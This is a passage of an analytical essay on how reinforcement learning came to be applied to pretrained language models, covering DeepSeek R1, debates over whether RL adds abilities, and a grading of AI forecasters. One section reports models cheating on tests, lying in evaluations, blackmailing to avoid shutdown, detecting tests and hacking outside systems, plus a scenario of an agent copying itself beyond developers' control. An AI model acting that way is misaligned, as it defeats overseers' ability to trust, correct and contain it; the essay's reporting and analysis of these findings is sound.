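Robotics offers a natural experiment because it can attract a lot of money but has few recordings of exactly what a person's muscles did. If the supply of recorded actions determines progress, general-purpose robots should lag behind software agents even with equal investment. Rapid progress after a surge of investment, without a new source of such recordings, would favour the funding explanation.

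## How reinforcement learning returned on top of language models

Once developers had good language models, they could apply RL to those instead of starting with a model that acted at random. For several years they used RL only modestly. Like Ziegler's team in 2019, ChatGPT's developers rewarded a model for answers that people liked, which improved how it behaved more than what it could do. Then in September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a reasoning model trained with RL, but published few details of the training.

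On the 2024 questions from AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, the December version of OpenAI's o1 got 79.2% right, up from 9.3% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Daya Guo, Dejian Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports both scores and introduces R1, a model of similar strength. DeepSeek explained how it built R1 and released the model, so R1 is a better test of the foundation claim than o1.

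### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a language model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. For its first experiment, R1-Zero, the team skipped the usual step of fine-tuning on worked examples. They gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, told it to reason before answering, and sampled 16 answers to each problem. A program checked each answer against the known result or ran the code on test cases. The model received rewards for correct answers and for marking off its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score the reasoning problems, because it had found that models learn to exploit errors in such a network's scoring.

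Training compares each answer with the others to the same question. If answer i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

RL makes the tokens of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and those of an answer with a negative advantage less likely. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and we ignore the reward for format, the advantages are:

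| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.9 | −0.3 |
| 4 | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| 12 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore has a strong effect, but if all 16 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, which is the train-ticket problem again. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 tries, while a model that solves it once in a thousand tries has less than a 2% chance.

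R1-Zero scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of RL and 77.9% at the end. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. Training used about 5.3 million answers (10,400 steps of 512 each), which is close to the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days. AlphaGo Zero could learn from that many games because every game produced a winner, whereas a language model with random weights would almost never solve a contest problem.

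R1-Zero's answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek presented this as reasoning that the model had developed by itself. That may be partly true, but according to the paper's appendix, V3-Base's training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that this exposure lets the model produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

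V3-Base's training text may also have included some of the AIME questions, because it runs to July 2024. The team removed passages that matched test questions but couldn't rule out paraphrases. However, R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese contest held after that date, so memorised questions probably explain little of its skill.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. To make the final model, R1, the team first fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of readable examples and then applied RL. They then did another round of fine-tuning, on about 800,000 examples, and a second round of RL. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely above R1-Zero, but it was much better at following instructions and at general writing.

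The second round of RL also rewarded helpfulness, which a neural network scored. When the team trained on these scores for too long, the reward kept rising while performance in programming contests fell, so they used the scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Ziegler's team had had much the same problem when its model learned to copy whole sentences.

This evidence strongly supports the foundation claim, at least for reasoning in text. DeepSeek concluded that pretrained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that developers could bring it out with hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power.

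### How much of the training is RL?

According to DeepSeek's paper, R1-Zero's RL took about 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. The whole project took 147,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives about 2.66 million GPU-hours for pretraining on the same type of chip. R1-Zero's RL therefore used about 4% as much computing as the pretraining it built on, a share small enough that LeCun's description of RL as the cherry on the cake was still roughly accurate in January 2025.

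It may no longer be right. In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI said it had run RL for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. That was a product announcement without a detailed breakdown, so it is much weaker evidence than DeepSeek's table. Comparable figures for the leading models of 2026 are scarce. But in *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 review of the field, Jan Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, called RL "a much bigger deal" than in 2022 and wrote that the increase in its scale was "by no means finished".

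Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that other companies had published results in which scores on mathematics contests rise log-linearly with training time, and that Anthropic saw the same on a wide variety of tasks. In a log-linear trend, each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same number of percentage points. If the first tenfold increase raises a score from 40% to 55%, the next should raise it to about 70%. The gains must eventually shrink, since no score can exceed 100%.

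Patel's objection that RL had no publicly known scaling law like the one for pretraining was slightly too strong. In October 2025, Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues had published "The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs", based on more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They fitted S-shaped curves that level off at a ceiling, and used the early part of a long run to predict the rest. Still, Patel had a point, because Kaplan's law describes one quantity, the loss on text. An RL curve has a ceiling that changes with the training recipe, and it describes success on whatever tasks the developers chose, so a smooth curve in mathematics is little help in predicting how well the model will run an office.

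### Does RL add abilities or bring them out?

A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems. It could also mean that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. To tell these apart, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many tries at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. For a problem that it solves with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success is

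1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model, which has had only pretraining, solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After RL, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its average score on a single try rises from 5% to 54%, but it can now solve fewer of the problems. With 256 tries at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve all ten, while the RL-trained model would solve only six.

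Yue and colleagues tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models trained by RL did better with one try, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. In another experiment, RL training raised success on the first try from 26.1% to 42.5% but reduced the share of problems solved within 256 tries.

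A model with enough tries might reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so the team read the solutions to the hardest school math problems the base model had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is very hard. By contrast, fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's solutions raised its score at every number of tries. That suggests the limit lay in how RL finds solutions rather than in what a small network can learn.

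Other researchers disputed how broadly this result holds. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting a correct answer as a success only when the reasoning is also correct, and argues that RL does encourage correct reasoning. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports the same crossing of the curves in some tests, but on AIME a 32-billion-parameter model trained by RL stayed ahead of its base model at every number of tries.

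The most helpful reply came from Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), who controlled all the data their models were pretrained on. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, they pretrained small networks on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied RL to problems of various lengths. On problems of the lengths used in pretraining, RL raised success on the first try but not within 128 tries, as Yue and colleagues would expect. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, did extend what the model could solve, including problems with 15 to 20 operations.

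Zhang and colleagues also changed the setting of the stories, for instance from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. When the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to carry the skill over to it. With 1%, RL worked well even on the hardest problems, so it needed only a little pretraining on the new setting. The networks had only 100 million parameters and were trained only on artificial problems, so the 1% figure may not hold for models like R1.

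Several experiments on combining skills had similar results, though they don't fully agree. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), RL taught a model to solve chains of three to five mathematical sub-problems if fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, RL did not help, even though the model could do the individual steps. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise reports that models which mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. But in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers, and found that the models could build kinds of expression they had not seen in training.

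This is largely because a problem on which every answer fails contributes nothing, as the table of advantages shows, so ordinary RL learns mainly from problems the model can already sometimes solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a way round this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They found problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 tries, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied RL. After three such rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 tries was 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary RL had lowered it by 0.5 points. Part of the gain came from the stronger model rather than from RL.

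In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a base model solved all 29 of the problems that RL had apparently taught it, given 64 tries at each. But these were school-level problems that it had solved 23.5% of the time on a single try, so they were never far beyond its ability. The same paper describes a case where most of the early improvement was in formatting, and some improvement in reasoning came only after 2,000 further steps.

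Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of the time, and suggested that larger-scale RL or practice over many steps in an environment might do better. Leading laboratories have since done far more of both. Their models have solved open problems in mathematics, so they can produce solutions nobody had written down. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that RL only makes a model repeat what it has read. These results don't refute Yue and colleagues, though, because the base models might have found the same solutions in enough tries, and outsiders can't sample the base models to check.

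Either answer is compatible with the foundation claim. If RL only brings out abilities the pretrained model already has, pretraining matters even more. If RL adds abilities, the experiments suggest that it still needs a few early successes or examples to build on. The dispute matters more to the question of whether pretraining is sufficient. A supporter could say that the text model contained the solutions all along, though a right answer that appears once in 256 tries is useful only if something can identify it.

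### Amodei, Silver and Sutton on what comes next

Amodei thinks RL is repeating the history of pretraining, which generalised better once developers used broader text. He told Patel that developers began RL with mathematics contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. He expects this breadth to produce general skill, as it did in pretraining. His 2017 memo had allowed for both kinds of training, so he could present this view as the same hypothesis he held then.

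Patel asked why, in that case, companies were building environments to teach models to use programs such as Excel and Slack, when a system that learned as people do would pick these up on the job. Amodei replied that the environments are there to help the model generalise, and don't need to cover every skill, just as pretraining doesn't need to cover every sentence. OpenAI's reasoning for Universe in 2016 was very similar. The main difference is that the agents now start from a language model, roughly as Branwen had imagined in 2020.

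Amodei gave a 90% chance of reaching what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His main technical doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, though he said that skills were already carrying over from tasks with clear answers. But Leike, at the same company, reported that his team had spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear answers and had made little progress.

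David Silver and Richard Sutton expect the balance to shift much further towards reinforcement learning. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), they argued that human data is running out in important fields and can't take AI much beyond what people already know. They predicted that agents would become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. The agents would learn continuously over months or years, act in the world as well as in conversation, and get rewards from measurable results such as a user's heart rate or an exam score.

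One of their main examples was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems. It started with around 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and generated 100 million more through RL, which makes it a good example of experience outgrowing human data. But AlphaProof also started from a pretrained language model, so it supports the claim that these models provide a foundation for RL.

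Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with Patel, arguing that language models learn to imitate what people say, have no real goal, and get no feedback from the world about whether they were right. Patel suggested they could still be a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton granted that this was possible in principle, but said researchers who start from human knowledge tend to have trouble moving beyond it until a more scalable method overtakes theirs. He expected this to happen to language models too, which would make them another case of his bitter lesson.

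This is the clearest current prediction against the foundation claim. It fits Sutton's view of history, in which AlphaGo Zero did better without human games. AlphaStar and the Minecraft experiments are evidence against the prediction, and so far no agent trained from scratch has come close to a language model across a wide range of work. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which intends to build systems that discover knowledge through their own experience. If the company produced a broadly capable agent without pretraining on human data, Sutton would have been right about the future, even though language models came first.

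### Did the worries about RL agents go away?

Much of the older writing on AI risk was about agents that pursue a reward in ways their designers didn't intend. GPT-3 only continued text, which made these arguments look less relevant. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had published proofs about when agents seek power, argued that some of the older arguments had been wrong from the start.

In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), Turner pointed out that training uses reward as a signal to strengthen whatever the network just did. The finished agent need not want reward, just as a person who learned to like cake through pleasant sensations need not want those sensations above everything else. In a 2024 essay, "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong", he complained that people had carried such mistakes over to language models with very little evidence.

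Turner's point about reward is good, but it removes less of the danger than it first seems to. Steven Byrnes largely agrees that an RL agent will tend to want the things that usually come before its reward, not the reward signal itself. But if people reward an agent by pressing a button, the agent might want to take control of the button even if it has no interest in the wiring behind it, and that would still be dangerous.

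Leike wrote that the early language models trained with a lot of RL had worried him during 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks by exploiting the test cases, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and its successor o3 "lies a lot". In test scenarios, most of these models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had described almost exactly the same kind of cheating in 2016, using the example of a cleaning robot, so at least that worry had only been postponed.

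Leike also reported that the problem shrank quickly. Anthropic measures misbehaviour by having one model put another into tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown, while a third judges how the tested model behaves. Scores improved greatly between May and November 2025, even as developers kept scaling up RL. Fairly simple changes to the training data brought blackmail and similar behaviour in these tests down to "essentially 0". This fits Byrnes's 2025 prediction that the companies would soon correct o3's dishonesty, which he called a minor problem.

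That evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a company testing its own models, and Leike called the method "very imperfect". Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Leike thought this had only a small effect on the results, because one model behaved better after his colleagues removed training data that had made it especially suspicious of tests. He also warned that alignment was still in "easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models did. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of hacking skill.

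Pretraining weakened Leike's old worry about agents with little grasp of human values, because a language model learns a great deal about what people care about before RL begins. The model won't necessarily act on what it has learned, but developers can at least describe good behaviour to it and reward it for complying.

Byrnes thinks this advantage may not last. In today's models, he argues, most of the behaviour comes from pretraining, and RL makes some of it more common. In the agents that he, Silver and Sutton expect, nearly all of it would come from RL. Silver and Sutton proposed letting people's feedback adjust the reward whenever an agent causes harm or distress. Byrnes replied that developers already correct their agents this way, and that it works as long as they can see a mistake and undo it. If an agent copies itself to computers its developers don't control, improving the reward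 function afterwards won't fix the problem.

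## How the forecasts score, and what they teach about forecasting methods

Silver and Sutton are betting that agents learning from their own experience will overtake models trained on human text, while Amodei is betting on RL applied to those models. It is too early to grade either bet, but we can grade similar bets that people made before GPT-3.

### Thirteen forecasters compared

The table grades thirteen people on the three claims. A dash means the person took no clear position. "Partly" means the statement pointed in the right direction but left out something important, such as text or the idea that agents trained from scratch would come later. GPT-3 settled the order claim in May 2020, so forecasts of the order made after that were too late. Nobody has tested the sufficiency claim cleanly, so the last column gives each person's position instead of a grade. An asterisk marks views known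 only or mainly from later recollection.

| Forecaster | Date | Position | Order | Foundation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahoney | 1999 | Text compression is a test for AI | – | – | For, in text |
| Legg | 2009 | A learned world model plus RL | – | Partly | – |
| Clark | 2016 | Environments over static datasets | Wrong | – | – |
| LeCun | 2016 | Prediction is the cake, RL the cherry | Partly | Partly | – |
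| Amodei* | 2017 | Scale and broad data over clever methods | – | – | – |
| Christiano* | 2017 | Planned to apply RL to language models | – | Partly | – |
| Irpan | 2018 | RL as the last step of training | – | Partly | – |
| Leike* | Before 2020 | Agents trained from scratch looked likely | Wrong | Wrong | – |
| Alexander | 2019 | GPT-2 is a step toward general AI | Partly | – | – |
| Marcus | 2020 | Learning from text alone won't do | – | – | Against |
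| Hubinger | May 2020 | Imitating language could compete with RL | Partly | – | – |
| Branwen | 2020 | Text models as components of RL agents | Too late | Right | – |
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | RL on pretrained models by 2025 | Too late | Right | – |

Nobody in the table gets full marks for the order claim, and some grades are debatable. Alexander picked the right system at the right time, so a generous grader could pass him. LeCun expected video to matter more than text, which a strict grader could treat as a fail.

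Forecasters did better on the foundation claim, with four partial successes before GPT-3 and two clear ones after it. It was probably easier to get right. Anyone who had watched an agent act at random for millions of steps could see that a better starting point would help, and AlphaGo had already started by learning from human games. Forecasters who wanted to get the order right also had to judge how fast two very different lines of research would move.

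Nearly half of the entries in the two graded columns are dashes. Most of the people with dashes were asking whether a method would work, or how to make it safe, and had no particular reason to say whether pretrained language models or reinforcement-learning agents would come first. Their silence should count as neither a mistake nor foresight.

### Did anyone predict the result in numbers?

To forecast GPT-3 numerically, someone had to estimate how well a network of that size would predict text and what it would be able to do as a result. OpenAI could estimate the first using the scaling law from Kaplan's team.

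Branwen's "Not that I know of" still seems the right answer to the second part. He gave the same reply in *The Scaling Hypothesis* when he asked whether anyone knew what even larger models would learn.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the gap between the two parts in late 2021, when they debated how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the debate. Christiano expected world output to double within four years before it ever doubled within one, although he gave about a one-in-three chance to something faster. Yudkowsky answered that progress can look smooth on a graph chosen afterwards and still come as a shock. If a machine's intelligence tripled every year, going from 5 to 15 on some scale might produce a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 would transform society.

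People discussing the debate online used GPT-3 as a test case. One participant had plotted years of results on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for testing language models. GPT-3's score was only a year or two ahead of the trend, so someone extending that trend in 2018 could have expected roughly the same score before long.

Branwen replied that nobody cares about the score, and that you can't tell from the numbers that a model with an error of 0.8 bits per character will be useful when one at 0.9 mostly isn't. He asked the other participant to name one person who had said in 2018 that models would start learning tasks from a few examples somewhere above 1.5 billion parameters. The participant couldn't, but thought Branwen was asking for a much more specific prediction than a forecast of the score.

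Yudkowsky agreed with Branwen, and admitted that he couldn't answer most of Branwen's questions about future models either. People on the other side asked him to name a sudden jump he expected, so they could bet on it. That was a fair request, because it is very hard to disprove a theory that predicts only that surprises will happen.

Another participant used the game of Go to describe what a useful trend would look like. Go programs have Elo ratings, which give the chance that one player beats another:

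P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the program's rating minus its opponent's. If a program is 400 points behind the best professional and gains 200 points a year, its chance of winning a game rises from 9% to 24%, 50%, 76% and 91% over four years. Newspapers would report humanity's defeat as sudden, but anyone with the graph could have predicted the year, because the professional's rating was already on it.

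Text prediction had few lines like that. Shannon's experiment had roughly measured human performance, but nobody had identified the loss at which a model starts to translate or add. When Google tested its chatbot Meena in early 2020, though, people's ratings of how sensible its replies were rose almost in a straight line as its prediction error fell, so a forecaster could perhaps have predicted better conversation. Arithmetic, which appeared abruptly in the largest GPT-3 model, was much harder to predict.

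I think each side was right about the part it looked at, but neither part was enough to determine which method would come first. Scores on Atari games had also been rising steadily.

### What researchers expected in 2016

The people in the table mostly wrote because they had strong views. The best source for ordinary opinion in the field is a survey from May and June 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports its results, from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 21% of those contacted. The researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, with 24 to 52 of them answering each question.

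Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities later checked which milestones AI had met by February 2023. Here are some of the medians beside the verdicts of Levermore (2023):

| Milestone | Median date | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Yes |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | No |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | No |
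| Play a random computer game like a novice after ten minutes | 2028 | No |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | Yes |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | No |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Yes |
| Write a history essay that earns high school grades | 2026 | No |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | Yes |

The researchers surveyed expected AI to master games and language at about the same time, with some games slightly earlier. The survey had no questions about methods, or about a single system that could do many of these things, so it can't directly test the claim about which would come first. But it gives little support to the idea that most of the field expected language to come long after games.

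Levermore concluded that text generation and coding had progressed faster than the researchers predicted, while games and robotics had progressed more slowly. He judged that AI had met one of the seven milestones that involve playing games and four of the ten that involve language or Python.

Some of those verdicts are disputable. In *Atari early* (April 2020), Grace judged that DeepMind's Agent57 had probably met the Atari milestone, because it beat a human baseline on all 57 games in the usual test set. She gives the median answer as 2026, so the milestone would have been met about six years early. StarCraft is less clear. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), programs took about 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level, but the survey asked about beating the very best players. If both milestones count as met, the total for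 games is three out of seven, and the difference from language disappears.

Levermore also gave the researchers a Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability someone gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They expected about 9 of the 32 milestones by then, and Levermore counted 10. When he shuffled their forecasts among the milestones at random, the score got worse, at 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that they knew which areas would move fastest.

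A tougher comparison is with a forecaster who knows nothing about individual tasks and gives all 32 the same 28% chance (9 out of 32). That forecaster scores 0.22, almost as good as the experts. Levermore rounded most of the experts' probabilities down, which probably worsened their score a little, so they may have had more skill than this suggests. Still, the experts seem to have been much better at guessing how many milestones AI would meet than which ones.

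The wording of the questions also affected the answers. The median forecast for when AI would have an even chance of composing a top-forty song was ten years, but the median forecast of its chance of doing so within ten years was 27.5%. With an effect that large, it is unwise to conclude much from a gap of a year or two between StarCraft and translation.

The forecasts were probably furthest off on mathematics. The median forecasts were about 2050 for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for undergraduates, and 2059 for routinely proving publishable theorems. Language models trained with RL have already solved some open problems.

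Later surveys suggest that progress kept surprising people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 2022 and 2023 the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11. The average shift was one year.

### Luck, hindsight and credit

Suppose 100 commentators each pick one of five routes to general AI at random. About 20 will pick the right one. If journalists then interview only those 20, the public will hear from people who seem to have foreseen the outcome but only guessed it.

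Suppose that 10 of the 100 have insight and pick correctly 60% of the time, while the other 90 guess and are right 20% of the time. On average, 6 of the insightful and 18 of the guessers will be right, so someone who got it right has a 25% chance of being insightful, up from 10% before. One success is some evidence of insight, but luck is still the more likely explanation. If everyone faces a second, unrelated question of the same kind, about 3.6 people from each group will get both right, so someone who does is equally likely to be insightful or a lucky guesser.

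This is why it would help to know how the forecasters in the table did on other questions. Kokotajlo's scenario can be checked on many points, some right and some wrong, so it is better evidence of his forecasting skill than a single lucky sentence would be.

Stated probabilities make it possible to measure credit more finely. If a forecaster gave 30% to the route that won and everybody else gave it 10%, the forecaster earns

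log₂(0.30 / 0.10) ≈ 1.6 bits

more than the others. If the route had lost, the forecaster would have fallen behind them by log₂(0.70 / 0.90), or about 0.4 bits. Going from 10% to 90% would have earned about 3.2 bits or cost the same amount. So a person can deserve credit for saying 30%, even though they thought the route would probably lose, and somebody who shouted that it was certain took a much bigger risk.

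None of the thirteen published a probability for the order claim before GPT-3, so nobody can do this calculation for them. Amodei remembers thinking in 2019 that scaling had a 50% chance of success. If other people would have said 10%, his forecast would score 2.3 bits better than theirs, but he reported the number after scaling had succeeded, and the 10% is a guess.

People's unreliable memories of what they predicted are a serious problem in scoring these forecasts. Gwern Branwen wrote in 2022 that, half a year after GPT-3, researchers were "scrambling to pontificate about how they had predicted it all along". He had been arguing for scale since 2020, so he may not have been a neutral observer. But those researchers had no earlier statements to point to, which suggests he was at least partly right.

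### Four rules and an older case

Would any simple rule have picked text over games in early 2019? There are four obvious candidates:

- Extrapolate measured curves.
- Ask which training signal is abundant.
- Discount spectacular demonstrations.
- Watch where insiders put their resources.

Rules like these are easy to fit to a case whose outcome is known, so we should also test them on an earlier contest between two ways of training networks.

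In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues found a way to train networks with many layers, which had usually learned badly when training started from random weights. They trained the first layer on unlabelled data until it captured the patterns there, then trained a second layer on the output of the first, and so on. They used labelled examples only at the end, to fine-tune the whole network. This unsupervised pretraining was popular for several years, partly because unlabelled data was much easier to get than labelled data.

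Both approaches produced famous results in 2012. That summer, a Google-led team described a network that had learned to recognise cats from 10 million unlabelled YouTube images, using 16,000 processor cores. In the autumn, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet contest with a network trained from random weights on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, and it was trained on only two GPUs. Larger labelled collections, faster chips and better network designs had removed much of the need for pretraining, and most computer vision researchers moved to labelled data.

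The winners still thought pretraining would help, and wrote in "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" that they had left it out to keep things simple. Three years before GPT-1 appeared, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton predicted in "Deep learning", a 2015 review in Nature, that unsupervised learning would become far more important in the longer term.

The rules do unevenly on the two cases:

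| Rule | Text or games, early 2019 | Unlabelled or labelled pictures, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolate curves | No clear choice | Labelled, correct for several years |
| Find the abundant signal | Text, with some help | Unlabelled, correct but years early |
| Discount demonstrations | Text | Would have dismissed the ImageNet win |
| Watch insiders | Agents, or no clear choice | Unlabelled, wrong for several years |

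At the start of 2017, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thought that measuring and extrapolating short-term progress might be well worth the effort, and he tested this on a small scale with his own forecasts. He gave a 60% chance that the best median Atari score would be between 400% and 500% by the end of the year, and a 60% chance that the best mean score would be between 1,500% and 4,000%. Both forecasts were right. He also gave a 70% chance to superhuman play at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where rewards are rare, and 70% to impressive transfer learning, where skill at one task carries over to another. Those two forecasts were wrong, although he later called the transfer forecast under-specified.

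Four forecasts prove very little, but the pattern makes sense. A curve is good evidence about what it measures. The curves for games measured skill at games, but the important question was whether that skill would transfer. OpenAI promised a benchmark for Universe that was meant to measure transfer. In text, the closest measure was GPT-1's rising scores on tasks it hadn't been fine-tuned for, and anyone extending that curve in 2018 would have been tracking the right quantity.

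Looking for an abundant signal has the best record of the four rules, but it isn't enough to single out text, since self-play and video are abundant too. To pick text, a forecaster must also ask whether the data is broad, whether it records what people did, and whether most of it is worth learning. Those are reasonable questions, but we may think of them only because we already know the answer.

The rule is even less useful for predicting timing. Someone who followed it in 2006 would have waited twelve years for GPT-1, and meanwhile seen systems trained on labelled data win nearly every contest in computer vision. Anyone planning a career or a company around the idea might reasonably have given up.

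It also can't be used to choose between methods that learn from the same data. Diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually removing noise, took over image generation after 2020, though the older methods had been using the same pictures. Branwen points out that nobody expected this, and by 2022 he hadn't even seen anyone try to explain in hindsight why they should have.

Discounting impressive demonstrations helps a forecaster judge the Dota 2 result, but it would also have meant dismissing AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, and GPT-2's best stories. A better method is to ask what made a demonstration possible and how often those conditions occur elsewhere. OpenAI Five needed a perfect simulator with a clear winner, which hardly any jobs provide. AlexNet needed labelled pictures and two GPUs, which plenty of other people could get. Irpan used much the same test in his 2018 essay when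 he listed the conditions under which RL succeeds.

Watching what insiders worked on would have been the least helpful method. In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI was working on Dota 2, robotics and GPT at the same time. Its robotics project, Dactyl, used RL to train a robot hand in simulation. An outsider counting these projects would have found two on RL agents and one on text.

That spread was sensible for a laboratory that didn't know which route would work, but a laboratory that picks three of five routes at random has a 60% chance of including the winner. OpenAI therefore deserves more credit for moving quickly once the results came in than for having GPT on its list. For an outsider, a change in insiders' spending is probably more informative than their list of projects, though the best time to forecast may have passed by the time the change is visible.

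Two cases are also a very small sample, and a different second case might have changed the ranking. Yudkowsky and Christiano had the same problem in 2021, when Yudkowsky compared AI to nuclear weapons and the first aeroplane, and Christiano compared it to ships and chess programs. As Astral Codex Ten notes, AI can be compared with so many things that you can get whatever answer you want.

### Today's rival bets

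The leading bet in 2026 is to keep adding RL to pretrained language models. The main alternatives are LeCun's models of the physical world and Silver and Sutton's agents.

Measured trends in performance favour language models with RL, because neither rival approach has a comparable record across a wide range of work. But Brundage's forecasts are a reason for some caution about what those trends will show. Rising scores in mathematics and coding are good evidence that those scores will keep rising, and weaker evidence that a model will learn a job over several months as a new employee does, which is the ability that LeCun and Sutton say is missing.

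The challengers do better under the abundance rule. Developers have already used much of the good text, while video is still plentiful and an agent can generate new experience for as long as it runs. LeCun's bet looks best under this rule, though the history of pretraining suggests that he could be right about the signal and still be wrong about the date by a decade. The difficulty for Silver and Sutton is that an agent learns much less from experience when it has no reliable way to tell whether it did well.

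Because of the same difficulty, people should give less weight to some of the most impressive results from the currently leading approach. A program can easily check the answer to a math contest problem, just as it can easily score a game of Go. Leike reported little progress on hard tasks without clear answers, which is a reason to take this concern seriously. The same applies to AlphaProof's results, because a computer can check every proof it writes.

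Companies are investing far more in language models than in the alternatives, but they would spend heavily on a product with paying customers whether or not it led to general AI. LeCun and Silver each left a large laboratory to pursue their ideas, which shows that they believe in them. But OpenAI's staff also believed in Universe, so conviction is weak evidence that an approach will work.

Taken together, the rules favour language models with RL for the next few years but give much less guidance about the years after that. People who disagree could make their forecasts easier to score by publishing a probability and a date. Suppose most people give a 5% chance that a broadly capable agent with no pretraining on human data will exist by 2035, and one of Sutton's supporters gives 30%. If the agent appears by then, the supporter finishes 2.6 bits ahead of them, and if it doesn't, about 0.4 bits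 behind.
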